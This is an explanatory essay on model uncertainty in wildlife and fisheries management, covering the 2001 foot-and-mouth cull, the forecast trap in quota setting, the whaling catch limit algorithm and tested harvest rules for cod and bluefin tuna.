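- The government's Veterinary Laboratories Agency used InterSpread, a simulation from New Zealand that represented several routes of infection separately, including the movement of animals, local spread and wind.

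The Cambridge–Edinburgh team used investigators' reports of which farm had infected which to estimate how risk fell with distance. These reports are often uncertain, and an investigator who can't find the source may blame the nearest infected farm, which would make the model exaggerate spread between neighbours. The model also treated each farm as a single point on a map, so it ignored whether a road or river separated two farms' fields. It reproduced the regional pattern well, but its simulations correctly identified only about 12% of the farms that had the disease, according to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*. Some of that inaccuracy is unavoidable because chance plays a large part in which farms catch the virus, but it still matters when a policy selects individual farms for culling.

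The models supported a faster and wider cull. From late March the government aimed to kill the animals on infected farms within 24 hours of diagnosis and those on all neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The culling on neighbouring farms became known as the contiguous cull.

*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that, by the end of the epidemic, 2,026 farms had been infected and the authorities had pre-emptively culled animals on another 8,570, more than four for each infected farm. It puts the number of animals killed at more than two million. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted more than six million, including animals that farmers could no longer feed or house because of the movement ban. Other estimates reach ten million.

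### Would the epidemic have ended anyway?

King defended the models in Parliament, saying they were "learning from the way this outbreak happened". He cited a figure of 17% for contiguous farms and pointed out that it came from the epidemic itself. Suppose 17% is the chance that a neighbour catches the disease. Suppose also that an infected farm has six neighbours and infects, on average, another 0.3 farms further away. The table compares this with a lower risk and assumes that the cull reaches all the neighbours in time. All the numbers except the 17% are invented.

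| Chance that each neighbour catches the disease | R without the contiguous cull | R with it | Infections prevented by culling six farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.32 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

In the first row, the epidemic grows unless the government culls neighbouring animals. In the second, it is already dying out, and the cull only shortens it. With the cull, R is 0.30 in both rows, so the decline looks the same. A model can forecast that decline accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened without the cull.

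Several veterinary scientists believe the second row is closer to the truth. Kitching and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Abuse of Mathematical Models*, objected that the government had based mass slaughter on unvalidated models. Mansley and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive Tension*, argued that the movement ban and the slaughter of infected herds had brought the spread under control a week before the contiguous cull began. They also criticised the models for using data from dissimilar epidemics and unrealistic assumptions about how infected herds shed the virus.

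The timing supports them, because the epidemic's relative growth rate was already falling when national culling began on 27 March. Animals take several days to show symptoms, so the cull could not have prevented cases that farmers reported in its first few days. But an epidemic can keep growing while its growth rate falls, and even after its peak it can infect many more farms.

The modellers' best defence is that the cull reduced this later spread. In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) simulated the epidemic with and without the cull. They found that fewer farms in total would lose their livestock if the government culled the animals on all neighbouring farms. The best extent of culling depended on how far and how easily the virus spread. The study can't settle the argument, because Keeling and Woolhouse co-wrote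 it and the critics dispute these same assumptions about spread.

The epidemic also had no unculled comparison areas like those in the badger trial. The government introduced the contiguous cull nationwide while it was also speeding up slaughter on infected farms and farmers were becoming more careful about visitors and vehicles. Where local officials spared some neighbouring farms, they may have chosen the ones least at risk, so comparing those farms with culled ones would be misleading.

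Tests on the slaughtered animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model. In a separate cull, the government killed sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms, partly because it feared they were spreading the disease unnoticed. Mansley and colleagues report that blood tests found infection in only one of the flocks tested. This is good evidence that hidden infection in those sheep was not driving the epidemic, but it doesn't show how many of the healthy flocks would have caught the disease later if they had lived.

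## Why the model that forecasts best can give the worse quota

Even a correct forecast of the foot-and-mouth epidemic could not show what would have happened without the contiguous cull. Quotas raise the same problem. A manager choosing a quota needs to know how the stock would respond to several catches, but boats will take only one of them. If the forecast for that catch proves right, this is good evidence about the chosen quota but much weaker evidence about the rejected ones.

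### Forecasting and intervening

A forecast of the English cormorant counts can be accurate and still useless for planning. Fishery owners may apply for shooting licences mainly when cormorants are already increasing. If so, an analyst could use a rise in applications to forecast more cormorants, and would often be right. But issuing more licences would not produce more cormorants. The forecast works only while owners apply for the same reasons as before, and a new policy may change those reasons.

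A model of births and deaths is less likely to make this mistake, because it represents how shooting affects the population. It can still fail if the records cover only a narrow range of population sizes. An unfished stock stays near its carrying capacity, so its records show the size at which growth stops but reveal little about how fast a smaller stock would grow. Records of a stock that has been fished hard for decades show how it grows when small but reveal little about its carrying capacity. In both cases many growth curves fit the data about equally well, and a new quota may move the stock to a size where those curves predict different growth rates.

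### Right every year, with a third of the catch lost

Suppose the invented stock really does have a surplus of 0.4N(1 − N/100), so the best a manager can do is to leave 50 and catch 10 a year. Two managers each use a wrong model:

Model A: surplus = 0.8N(1 − N/100)

Model B: surplus = 0.64N(1 − N/40)

| Stock left after fishing | True surplus | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
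| 20 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | −8 |

Model A predicts twice the true surplus at every stock size, so its curve is higher but still peaks at 50. A manager who uses it to set a fixed escapement leaves 50, expects to find 70 the next year and finds 60. The boats then take the 10 above the escapement. The forecast is badly wrong every year, but the catch is still the largest the stock can sustain.

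Model B predicts the largest yearly catch when a stock of 20 is left after fishing. A manager who follows it leaves 20, expects to find 26.4 the next year, and finds exactly that. The yearly catch is 6.4 instead of the possible 10, a loss of 36%, and the sea holds far fewer fish than it could. Because every forecast is correct, the manager's records don't show that anything is wrong.

Model B's forecasts are more accurate when the stock starts below a size of 40, and Model A's are more accurate when it starts above 40. A scientist comparing the models on a stock already fished down to 20 would therefore choose Model B, and the quotas from Model B would keep the stock at a size where its forecasts are the more accurate ones.

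Even closing the fishery would not reveal the error quickly. In the first year the stock would grow from 20 to 26.4, as Model B predicts. A year later it would be 34.2 instead of the predicted 32.1, and the year after that 43.2 instead of 37.4. A survey with an error of 15% could easily miss the first difference and might miss the second.

Model A gives good results only under the escapement rule. A fixed quota set at its MSY of 20 would soon destroy the stock. Its MSY harvest rate of 40% equals the true growth rate, so harvesting that fixed proportion would also drive the stock to zero, only more slowly. Harvesting at Model B's rate of 32% would hold the stock at 20 and keep producing 6.4. Which model is better for management therefore depends on which harvest rule the manager will use.

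### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) showed that the same thing can happen in more realistic simulations. The first has five species: cormorants, striped bass, and the three competing kinds of river herring that both eat. The manager wants to protect the cormorants while people fish for bass and herring. Half of the manager's score depends on the cormorants and a quarter on each fishery. The manager can count only the bass and the cormorants, and must set the fishing effort at the start and keep to it.

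Boettiger gave this manager two simplified models, both consistent with the limited historical data. Each treated the three kinds of herring as one. The first otherwise matched the real food web closely, though its figures for herring growth were less accurate because nobody had counted the herring. The second left out bass predation on herring and oversimplified the link between herring and cormorants.

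The first model forecast both bass and cormorants accurately well into the future. But the best policy according to that model led to steady declines and achieved only 38% of the score a manager with the true model could have reached. A manager using the first model would have had no reason to doubt it, because it had predicted the declines. The second model was too optimistic about bass and too pessimistic about cormorants, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted range, yet its policy scored almost as well as the best possible one.

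The cause of such a result is hard to find in a web of five species, so Boettiger's second simulation used a single stock and a manager who could change the quota every year. For each candidate model, a computer worked out the best catch at every possible stock size, taking later decisions into account. The resulting policy is optimal if the model is right, so careless use of the models could not explain a poor result.

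Boettiger then scored the forecasts over 100 runs of 100 years each, using a method under which no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The models had not been fitted to the test data, which rules out overfitting, where a model matches accidents in past data and then predicts badly. One model forecast far better than the other, both with fishing and without, but its quotas left a much smaller stock and earned substantially less money.

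The explanation is the same as for Models A and B. When randomness is small and future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is to leave the stock at the size where it grows fastest. Any model that puts the peak of the growth curve at the right stock size leads to that policy, even if it gets the curve's height wrong. Boettiger's more accurate model followed the true curve closely but put the peak at too small a stock, while the other model put the peak in the right place but was otherwise far from the true curve.

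This agreement weakens a little if the manager discounts future catches, because the best stock to leave is then the one at which the slope of the surplus curve equals the discount rate. At 4% a year, that stock is 45 under the true curve, 47.5 under Model A and 18.75 under Model B. Model A no longer gives the exact answer, but it is still much closer than Model B.

### When learning makes the outcome worse

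A manager who doubts every model might avoid choosing between them, usually by giving each model a probability, basing the quota on the whole set, and raising the probability of the models that forecast well. Suppose a manager is 99% sure of Model A, and actual numbers vary around a correct forecast with a standard deviation of 2. From a stock of 20, Model A predicts growth to 32.8 and Model B predicts growth to 26.4. If the manager then counts 26.4, that result is about 167 times as likely under Model B as under Model A. The probability of Model A falls from 99% to 37%, and a second result favoring Model B as strongly would cut it to 0.4%.

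Boettiger's simulated manager also started with 99% confidence in the model that gave the good policy. A single year of data made the manager nearly certain of the other model. Catches and the stock fell and stayed lower than if the manager had ignored the new data. The value of information is the expected result with the information minus the expected result without it. Here it was −58% of what the good policy would have earned. With 42 candidate models instead of two, it was still −32%.

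Information normally can't make a manager worse off on average, because the manager is free to ignore it. That reasoning depends on the manager's probabilities being sound, which requires the true model, or one equivalent to it, to be among the candidates, and in Boettiger's simulations it wasn't. When every candidate is wrong, updating shifts weight towards the model whose forecasts are closest to the data, whether or not that model also puts the peak in the right place.

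The size of the loss depends heavily on the starting point. Boettiger's manager began with an almost perfect policy, so learning could improve the results only slightly but could make them much worse. If the manager of the invented stock had instead begun with a third model that peaks at 10, the same learning would have helped. Leaving 10 yields 3.6 a year, and switching to Model B would raise the catch to 6.4. The experiment shows that updating can do harm, but it cannot show how often, because it used only one starting belief, and a favourable one.

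The evidence also comes entirely from simulations. Boettiger acknowledges that no number of such examples can show how common the trap is in real management. He expects it to be more common in complex ecosystems where managers can observe only some of the species and have few possible actions, which describes many real cases. In the single-species simulation, a more flexible statistical model could have represented the true curve and avoided the trap, given enough data, but a real manager can never be sure of having such a model.

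All this is a reason to test the policy as well as the forecast, and to ask which feature of the model the quota depends on. It is not a reason to prefer models that forecast badly, because most of them probably put the peak in the wrong place too, and Model A would have been disastrous under two of the three common harvest rules. Under a fixed escapement, the quota depends on the position of the peak, so the most useful data come from stock sizes on both sides of it. Extending the northern cod model back to 1954 helps because it adds years when the stock was much larger, provided that the sea has not changed so much that data from those years no longer apply.

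Boettiger's main remedy is to consider a wider range of models. A manager can also try a quota that none of the models recommends, to observe the stock at a size where the models may fail. Some methods avoid forecasts altogether, including reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns a policy by trial and error.

### A nearly perfect model of a fish pond

In Boettiger's simulations, accurate forecasts led to bad decisions. A group of philosophers and statisticians has argued that accurate forecasts may be out of reach in the first place, even for a model that is almost exactly right. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond of fish that breed every week. If x is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, a modeller believes that

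next week's x = 4x(1 − x)

while the true rule is

next week's x = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.32(x − 2x³ + x⁴)

The two curves almost coincide on a graph. Their values for the next week differ most at an x of about 0.853, where the model gives 0.500 and the true value is 0.495.

The pond is chaotic, which means small differences grow quickly. In the modeller's equation they roughly double each week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week would reach 0.64 by the eighth, more than half the range that x can take.

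Chaos of this kind produces the "butterfly effect", in which a tiny error in measuring the present ruins a forecast of the distant future. Forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. Frigg and colleagues did this for the pond with 1,024 starting points, once with the true equation and once with the modeller's. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but not at all after eight, so by then the modeller was confident of outcomes that would not happen.

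Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 random starting positions. After eight weeks, the modeller's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example. They call this the hawkmoth effect. Running the wrong equation from more starting points does not help, because every run contains the same error.

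Four-week forecasts looked safe, so Frigg and colleagues tested them with an imaginary casino, where the modeller offers bets on the state of the pond in four weeks. The odds would be fair if the model's probabilities were right. If the model gives an outcome a 1% chance, the casino pays £100 for each £1 staked. If the true chance is 5%, the gambler gains an average of £4 for each £1 staked. Nine gamblers, who knew no more than the casino, each started with £1,000 and bet a tenth of their money each round on outcomes within a certain range of probabilities. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 starting positions, it usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted more than 40.

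Fisheries managers also rely on small probabilities. The mackerel trigger, for instance, is meant to leave only about a 5% chance that the stock is really below its limit. As in the casino example, a forecast can look accurate overall and still lead to losses because its estimates of unlikely events are wrong.

Frigg and colleagues suggest giving every outcome a minimum probability. When the minimum was 5%, two gamblers still made money from the casino. At 10% one did, and at 20% none did. But a manager who must keep the risk of a collapse below 5% could never open a fishery if that risk always counted as at least 20%. Frigg and colleagues leave open how to make decisions with such adjusted odds.

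### How far does the pond example reach?

Frigg and colleagues meant their conclusion to be general, and their main targets included detailed climate projections. They argued that nobody should use a nonlinear model for prediction without first showing that it is structurally stable, which roughly means that a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only slightly. Mathematicians have proved that stability is typical of smooth systems with two variables that change continuously, but not of systems with more. Frigg and colleagues admitted that the last step in their argument, from unstable equations to bad probabilities, was plausible but not rigorously proved.

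In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) replied that most of these claims are overstated. They argued that the pond supports a conclusion about other models only by analogy, and that many of the models climate scientists use differ from it in ways that matter.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that small changes in structure ruin forecasts in some cases, but ask how common those cases are. They consider the supposedly small change in the pond contrived. They also point out that a structurally unstable model need not make large errors. Suppose a model keeps a population constant when it really grows by 0.1% a year. The model is unstable because growth without limit is different in kind from no change, but after ten years its forecast is wrong by only 1%. They conclude that scientists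 have to judge each model separately.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that these criticisms fail. The philosopher Vincent Lam reviewed the dispute in *Climate modelling and structural stability* (2021) and found that both sides accept that structural error can be a real problem. They disagree mainly about how widely it applies. The mathematics does not settle this, because a theorem about all possible systems can hold even if whole classes of useful models are stable.

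For harvested animals, the case-by-case view is more convincing. The invented stock with r = 0.4 isn't chaotic, and without fishing it recovers about 40% of any small shortfall each year. If a model of it were wrong by 0.5 every year, the same share of carrying capacity as in the pond, its forecasts would never drift more than about 1.25 from the truth. With a 20% harvest, that limit would be 2.5.

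But a small structural error can also do great damage without chaos. A 20% harvest destroyed the invented stock because of an Allee effect too small to notice when the stock was large. Tipping points are probably a more serious danger for fisheries than the chaos in the pond.

The pond would be easy to manage. The best weekly policy is to leave x at 0.375 under the modeller's equation and at about 0.377 under the true one, and the difference in catch is less than a hundredth of one per cent. Harvesting also removes the chaos, since each week starts from the same number of fish. The modeller would expect x to be 0.938 a week later and would find 0.936. The model is useless for forecasting the unfished pond eight weeks ahead, but it would give an almost perfect quota as long as someone could count the fish every week.

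### Do complex models repay their cost?

One response to structural error is to build a more detailed model. Holden, Plagányi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-benefit analysis of ecosystem modelling to support fisheries management*, found no published figures on what this costs, so they collected some from Fisheries Queensland and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Contracts are confidential, so the paper gives costs as multiples of the median cost of a single-species assessment.

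| Type of model | Cost relative to a typical single-species assessment |
|---|---|
| Single species | 0.24 to 2.66 |
| Intermediate ecosystem model, usually with 3 to 10 interacting parts | 1.6 to 11.6 |
| Atlantis, a very detailed ecosystem model, typically with hundreds of parts | 6.3 to 42 |

The ranges overlap, so a cheap ecosystem model can cost less than an elaborate single-species model. The figures cover the labour of processing data, building and analysing the model, and reporting the results. They leave out collecting the data and keeping the model up to date. The Atlantis figures are for its first use in a fishery, when most of the development happens.

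Agencies have rarely used ecosystem models to set quotas. Holden and colleagues cite a survey of 1,250 stock assessments, of which only two modeled how species affect one another. Another 24 treated some part of the ecosystem as an outside influence on the stock.

The benefits are harder to measure. Holden and colleagues knew of only one study, by Dichmont and colleagues in 2017, that had compared both the costs and the benefits of different kinds of fisheries model. Dichmont and colleagues found that assessments that followed each age group were worth the extra expense, including the cost of the data. Simpler methods either let stocks decline or required quotas so cautious that boats lost catch they could safely have taken. Where stocks declined, the lost catch was worth orders of magnitude more than the assessments cost. But the study did not separate the benefit of better models from that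 of better data, or include ecosystem models.

Holden and colleagues illustrate such a comparison with an invented fishery in which more species are found to be at risk when the model is more complex. The first three columns of figures are theirs, in thousands of dollars except for the number of species.

| Model used to set the harvest | Cost of model | Value of catch | Species kept above 20% of carrying capacity | Catch minus cost |
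|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus production, one species | 30 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,470 |
| Surplus production, two species | 60 | 3,500 | 2 | 3,440 |
| Age groups, one species | 100 | 5,000 | 1 | 4,900 |
| Age groups, plus a second species caught by accident | 130 | 4,800 | 2 | 4,670 |
| Intermediate ecosystem model | 300 | 4,500 | 3 | 4,200 |
| Complex ecosystem model | 1,500 | 4,000 | 4 | 2,500 |

Both surplus production models are poor choices here, because another model protects at least as many species and earns more. Among the remaining models, protecting a third species costs $470,000, and protecting a fourth costs a further $1.7 million, most of which is the price of the model. That price does not rise in proportion to the catch, so a large fishery can afford a complex model much more easily than a small one.

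The example assumes that each added layer of detail reveals a real danger and leads to a better harvest. That does not always happen. In Boettiger's first simulation, the model with the more realistic food web produced a much worse policy. Holden and colleagues report that the few fisheries studies to test complexity against field data found that models of intermediate complexity predicted best, but such research has focused more on accuracy than on what happened to the fishery.

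Extra detail is worth paying for when it could change the decision, as splitting the South African hake into two species did. The manager relying on Model B would gain much less from a model 42 times as expensive if scientists fitted it to the same records. Those records all come from a stock of about 20, so they contain almost no information about how the stock would grow at 50. The money might be better spent compensating crews while the stock grows large enough to find out.

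## Testing harvest rules against many possible models

The manager who trusted Model B chose one model and worked out the quota from it. A manager can instead collect several models that fit the records, simulate several harvest rules under every model, and look for a rule that gives acceptable results whichever model is right. Hill and colleagues describe this as a shift from "optimal" to "adequate" management, since rival models seldom agree on the optimum. Whale scientists developed the approach in the 1980s, after two other ways of setting quotas had failed.

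### From blue whale units to a tested rule

From the mid-1940s, whaling nations shared a single Antarctic quota measured in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded. A quota of 16,000 units allowed whalers to kill 16,000 blue whales or 96,000 sei whales. The quota limited the supply of oil but protected no particular species, so whalers could keep killing blue whales as they became rare and fill the rest of the quota with fin whales. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) dropped the unit in 1972.

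In 1975 the commission adopted a procedure that treated each stock separately. Whalers could take up to 90% of the MSY from an abundant stock, but nothing from a stock more than 10% below the size that produces the MSY. Scientists usually assumed that a stock produces the MSY at 60% of its original size, so protection began at 54%.

Scientists needed each stock's original size, present size and MSY to apply the procedure. They had few surveys, and whales breed so slowly that even decades of counts reveal little about their productivity. Scientists who made different assumptions could put the same stock in different categories, and the procedure had no rule for what to do when they disagreed. The commission recognised in 1992 that the rules were deficient, according to IWC (1998).

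In 1982 the commission voted to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, partly because nobody could calculate safe limits. Hammond and Donovan report that the replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, took eight years to develop and that the commission adopted it in 1994. Five teams had proposed rules and tested them on the same simulated whale populations, and the commission's scientists chose the one designed by Justin Cooke.

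### The catch limit algorithm

Cooke's rule, the catch limit algorithm, needs only two kinds of data: the number of whales killed each year, and survey estimates of abundance with their margins of error. It uses them to estimate the stock's size N, its productivity µ, and D, its present size as a share of its original size. The catch limit is then

limit = 3µ(D − 0.54)N

or zero if D is 0.54 or less, the same protection level as in the 1975 procedure. For an invented stock that originally had 25,000 whales, with µ = 0.02, the limit is 312 whales a year at a stock of 20,000, 54 at 15,000, and zero at 13,500.

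The algorithm calculates the catch limit for a wide range of values of µ and D, giving more weight to values that fit the data better. The final limit is the one with 40.2% of the total weight below it. Because this is lower than the median, poorer data mean a smaller catch. Suppose the median is 200 whales and the possible limits follow a log-normal distribution. The final limit is about 190 if the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 0.2, and about 164 if it is 0.8.

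The model inside the algorithm has no ages, sexes or feeding grounds. Cooke kept it simple because it only has to produce a safe catch limit, and a more detailed model would need numbers that nobody can estimate. The scientists put the complexity into the simulations used to test the algorithm. As Hill and colleagues describe, some simulated surveys had a bias that changed over time. In other trials, carrying capacity and productivity rose or fell, or disasters killed half the population once every 50 years on average. The algorithm treats carrying capacity and productivity as constant, so these trials tested whether it could set safe limits even when its assumptions were wrong.

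Before using the procedure for a particular species and region, scientists must run further trials with models fitted to local data. They rate each trial's plausibility as high, medium or low, and the version of the procedure they choose has to protect the whales in every trial rated high. The ratings are judgements, because the scientists doubted they could calculate valid statistical weights.

The IWC has never used the procedure to set a commercial quota. It also wanted a wider system of inspectors and international observers, but its members never agreed on one. The zero limits were still in force more than a decade after the commission adopted the procedure (IWC 2005), and they remain in force today. The commission's scientists have, however, designed similar rules for Indigenous subsistence hunts of bowhead and grey whales.

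Norway and Japan have used versions of the algorithm on their own authority. When Japan left the whaling convention in 2019, Japan's RMP Team used Norwegian computer code to calculate catch limits for sei, Bryde's and minke whales. The team tuned the algorithm so that a simulated stock in a standard trial ends at about 60% of its original size after a century, whereas the IWC had chosen 72%. The lower setting allows larger catches, so these hunts are not a test of the rule as the IWC adopted it.

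### Testing a rule step by step

Fisheries scientists call the general method "management strategy evaluation". South Africa has used it to design rules for hake, anchovy, pilchard and rock lobster. The invented stock with K = 100 can serve as an example.

Managers first state their objectives and turn them into performance measures that a computer can calculate. For example, "a healthy stock and a good catch" might become "the largest catch that keeps the stock at 40 or more". Hill and colleagues suggest using no more than about seven measures, because decision makers given a long list concentrate on only a few.

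Scientists then build the operating models, which are simulated "true" populations. This example uses four. The first is the logistic stock with r = 0.4, and the second has r = 0.3. The third has r = 0.4 and an Allee effect, so a stock smaller than 10 shrinks even without fishing. In the fourth, r is 0.4 but every survey counts 50% too many fish.

The scientists also list candidate rules and specify the data each one uses. The computer generates a survey from an operating model, applies a rule to that survey, removes the resulting catch from the simulated stock and moves on to the next year. The rule never uses the true stock size, which a real manager wouldn't know. Because each catch affects the next survey, scientists call this closed-loop simulation. A real evaluation repeats it many times with random good and bad years. The table leaves out that variation and shows where the stock and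 the yearly catch settle from a starting size of 70. For the escapement rule, the stock shown is the amount left after fishing.

| Rule | r = 0.4 | r = 0.3 | Allee effect | Counts 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 8 | stock 72, catch 8 | collapse | stock 60, catch 8 | stock 72, catch 8 |
| 20% of the count | stock 50, catch 10 | stock 33, catch 6.7 | collapse | stock 25, catch 7.5 |
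| 15% of the count | stock 63, catch 9.4 | stock 50, catch 7.5 | stock 54, catch 8.1 | stock 44, catch 9.8 |
| 10% of the count | stock 75, catch 7.5 | stock 67, catch 6.7 | stock 71, catch 7.1 | stock 63, catch 9.4 |
| Escapement of 50 | stock 50, catch 10 | stock 50, catch 7.5 | stock 50, catch 8 | stock 31, catch 8.5 |

Only the 15% and 10% rules keep the stock above 40 under all four models, and the 15% rule always gives the larger catch. A manager who was certain of the first model would prefer to take 20%. Taking 15% instead would reduce the catch by 6% if the first model is right, but would prevent a collapse if the third is.

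The evaluation covers only the rules that someone proposed. For instance, a rule that takes 15% from a large stock and nothing from a stock below 30 might do better than any in the table. Scientists can reduce this problem by using a computer to search for good rules, but the search still tests them on the same operating models.

A more serious problem is that those models may all omit the same danger. The table includes the Allee effect and the inflated counts only in separate models. If both are present, the 15% rule actually takes 22.5% of the stock each year and destroys it within a few decades, while the 10% rule holds it at 54. A fifth model that combined them would reveal this. But ten uncertain features with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and scientists can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

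Managers agree in advance on the exceptional circumstances in which they may suspend a harvest rule. These usually include evidence that the stock is in a state the operating models did not cover, loss of the data the rule needs, and catches far above the quota. Without such a list, managers might keep following a rule after its tests no longer applied, or abandon it whenever they disliked the quota.

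The process is also slow and expensive. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission agreed on a tested rule for Pacific bluefin tuna after ten years of research and mediation. At the same meeting, the commission failed to agree on one for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack. A valuable international fishery can justify this effort, but most populations can't. It is much cheaper to test one simple rule on a whole class of animals and then apply it to each population.

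### A one-line rule for seals and dolphins

The United States has used such a rule since 1994 to judge how many marine mammals fishing gear can kill by accident without depleting a population. The limit, known as potential biological removal, is

limit = minimum abundance × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

If the minimum population estimate is 10,000 animals, half the maximum growth rate is 0.02 and the recovery factor is 0.5, the limit is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 deaths a year. The rule requires neither a carrying capacity nor a history of catches. In the logistic model, half the maximum growth rate is the MSY harvest rate, and the minimum estimate and recovery factor add caution.

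Wade (1994), in *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*, used simulations to decide how cautious to make the limit on kills. Each simulated population had a carrying capacity of 10,000 and a survey every four years, and the number killed each year varied randomly around the limit. Wade wanted 95% of populations to be above about 60% of carrying capacity after 100 years, including those that started at 30%. Populations that started at 60% also still had to be there after 20 years.

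He first set the recovery factor to 1, so that it had no effect, and assumed that the data were imprecise but unbiased. The populations met the targets if the minimum abundance was the 20th percentile of the survey estimate, which the true number has about an 80% chance of exceeding.

Wade then ran trials with worse data and less favorable assumptions. In separate trials, fishing gear killed twice as many animals as the records showed, surveys counted twice as many animals as there were, or the population's maximum growth rate was half the assumed value. In others, the surveys were less precise than scientists believed, the number of deaths varied more, or the time between surveys doubled. A recovery factor of 0.5 for seals and 0.65 for whales and dolphins met the targets, or came close, in every trial. By 1998 Wade had settled on 0.5 for both groups.

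Using the percentile also means that more precise surveys allow higher limits. If the best estimate is 10,000 animals and its standard error is 20% of that, the minimum is about 8,500 and the limit is 85. With a standard error of 80%, the minimum is about 5,500 and the limit is 55. A fishing industry that finds the limit too strict therefore has a reason to help pay for a better count.

Wade introduced the problems one at a time, so his trials, like the invented table, don't show what happens when problems occur together. If surveys count twice as many animals as there are and half the deaths go unrecorded, the actual kill is four times what managers intend. A recovery factor of 0.5 cuts that kill only by half.

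ASCOBANS, a European agreement to protect small whales, dolphins and porpoises, has long used a simpler limit, classing human-caused deaths above 1.7% of the best abundance estimate as unacceptable. For an estimate of 10,000 that is 170 animals, twice the American limit when the estimate comes from a good survey. A working group began reviewing this standard in 2023, and Evans and Cooke (2026) have now applied simulation to it in *Simulation Study on Removal Rates Consistent with the ASCOBANS Conservation Objective*. Cooke also designed the whaling algorithm.

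### Cod and pollock in New England

Closed-loop simulation can also help when scientists know that an assessment is faulty but can't find the cause. For cod in the Gulf of Maine, whose assessments keep lowering earlier estimates, Huynh and colleagues built one operating model for each possible explanation: hidden catches, extra natural deaths, and some of both. The explanation matters because the maximum sustainable yield is 9,198 tonnes in the hidden-catch model but 657 tonnes in the natural-death model.

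The team tested five procedures for setting the catch. Four used one of the two existing cod assessments, either unadjusted or with its biomass estimate lowered to correct for the usual size of past revisions. The fifth averaged the catch advice from the two unadjusted assessments. The team ran each procedure 100 times under each operating model, simulating 50 years per run with a new assessment every three years.

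When natural mortality was high, the stock crashed under the uncorrected procedures, including the average, but not under the corrected ones. When hidden catches were the only problem, the average performed better than one of its two assessments and worse than the other. Averaging can't remove an error that both assessments share. If they estimate 130 and 150 fish when there are 100, the average is still 40 too many. The comparison slightly disadvantages averaging, though, because the team did not test an average of the corrected assessments.

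Even the corrected procedures performed poorly. Under both models with high natural mortality, all five procedures led to overfishing more often than not. The team also simulated a manager who knew the truth and fished at 75% of the MSY rate. This manager almost never overfished, and the stock recovered under all three models. The poor results therefore came from the assessments, and a better choice among the five procedures could only reduce the damage. Correcting the estimates was still justified, even without knowing why they were wrong.

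For pollock, the uncertainty was how well surveys catch large fish. All five procedures were likely to keep the stock above the danger level, so the correction mainly reduced catches in the first decade. A precaution that prevented a crash in cod therefore protected pollock against a decline that was already unlikely.

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether they could identify the true operating model from later data. They used the share of mature fish in surveys and the size of the revisions to guess which of the three models had produced each simulated record. For cod, the guesses were right 50–80% of the time under the more informative procedures, compared with 33% by chance. For pollock, they were often little better than chance. Managers may have to use a rule for decades without learning which explanation was right.

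### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted its first tested rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna in November 2022. Every three years, the rule sets one quota for the western Atlantic and another for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. Each quota is a fixed share of the fish in that area, which scientists estimate by combining several indices of abundance. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* reports an expected 60% chance over 30 years that both stocks are large enough and neither suffers overfishing. Wade's simulations used a higher standard of 95%.

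The rule set a western quota of 2,726 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025. Boats caught 2,564 tonnes there in 2023, but in 2024 they caught 2,961 tonnes, which was 9% over the quota. In the east, the 2024 catch of 39,426 tonnes was within the quota of 40,570 tonnes.

In 2025, before the commission set the next quotas, scientists received a new kind of evidence about the western stock. Geneticists had compared the DNA of about 9,000 adult tuna with that of about 4,000 larvae from the Gulf of Mexico and found 56 pairs of parent and offspring. Fewer matches in such a search imply a larger population. The comparison gave an estimated spawning biomass of 21,000 tonnes for 2018, which was higher than in most of the 48 operating models behind the rule but within their range.

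The scientists could not agree whether the genetic evidence was an exceptional circumstance. Some argued that it greatly changed their understanding of the stock's size, while others argued that the tests had already covered a stock this large. The scientists gave the commission two sets of quotas, one from the original rule and one from a version retuned to the genetic evidence.

| Yearly quota for 2026–2028 (tonnes) | East | West |
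|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| Retuned rule | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| Commission's decision | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

In the east, the commission used the original rule, which allowed the larger catch. In the west, it set a quota higher than either version allowed, at exactly 120% of the original rule's figure. That is the most that boats can catch before the excess itself counts as an exceptional circumstance (ICCAT 2025), so the quota uses up the whole tolerance for excess catches.

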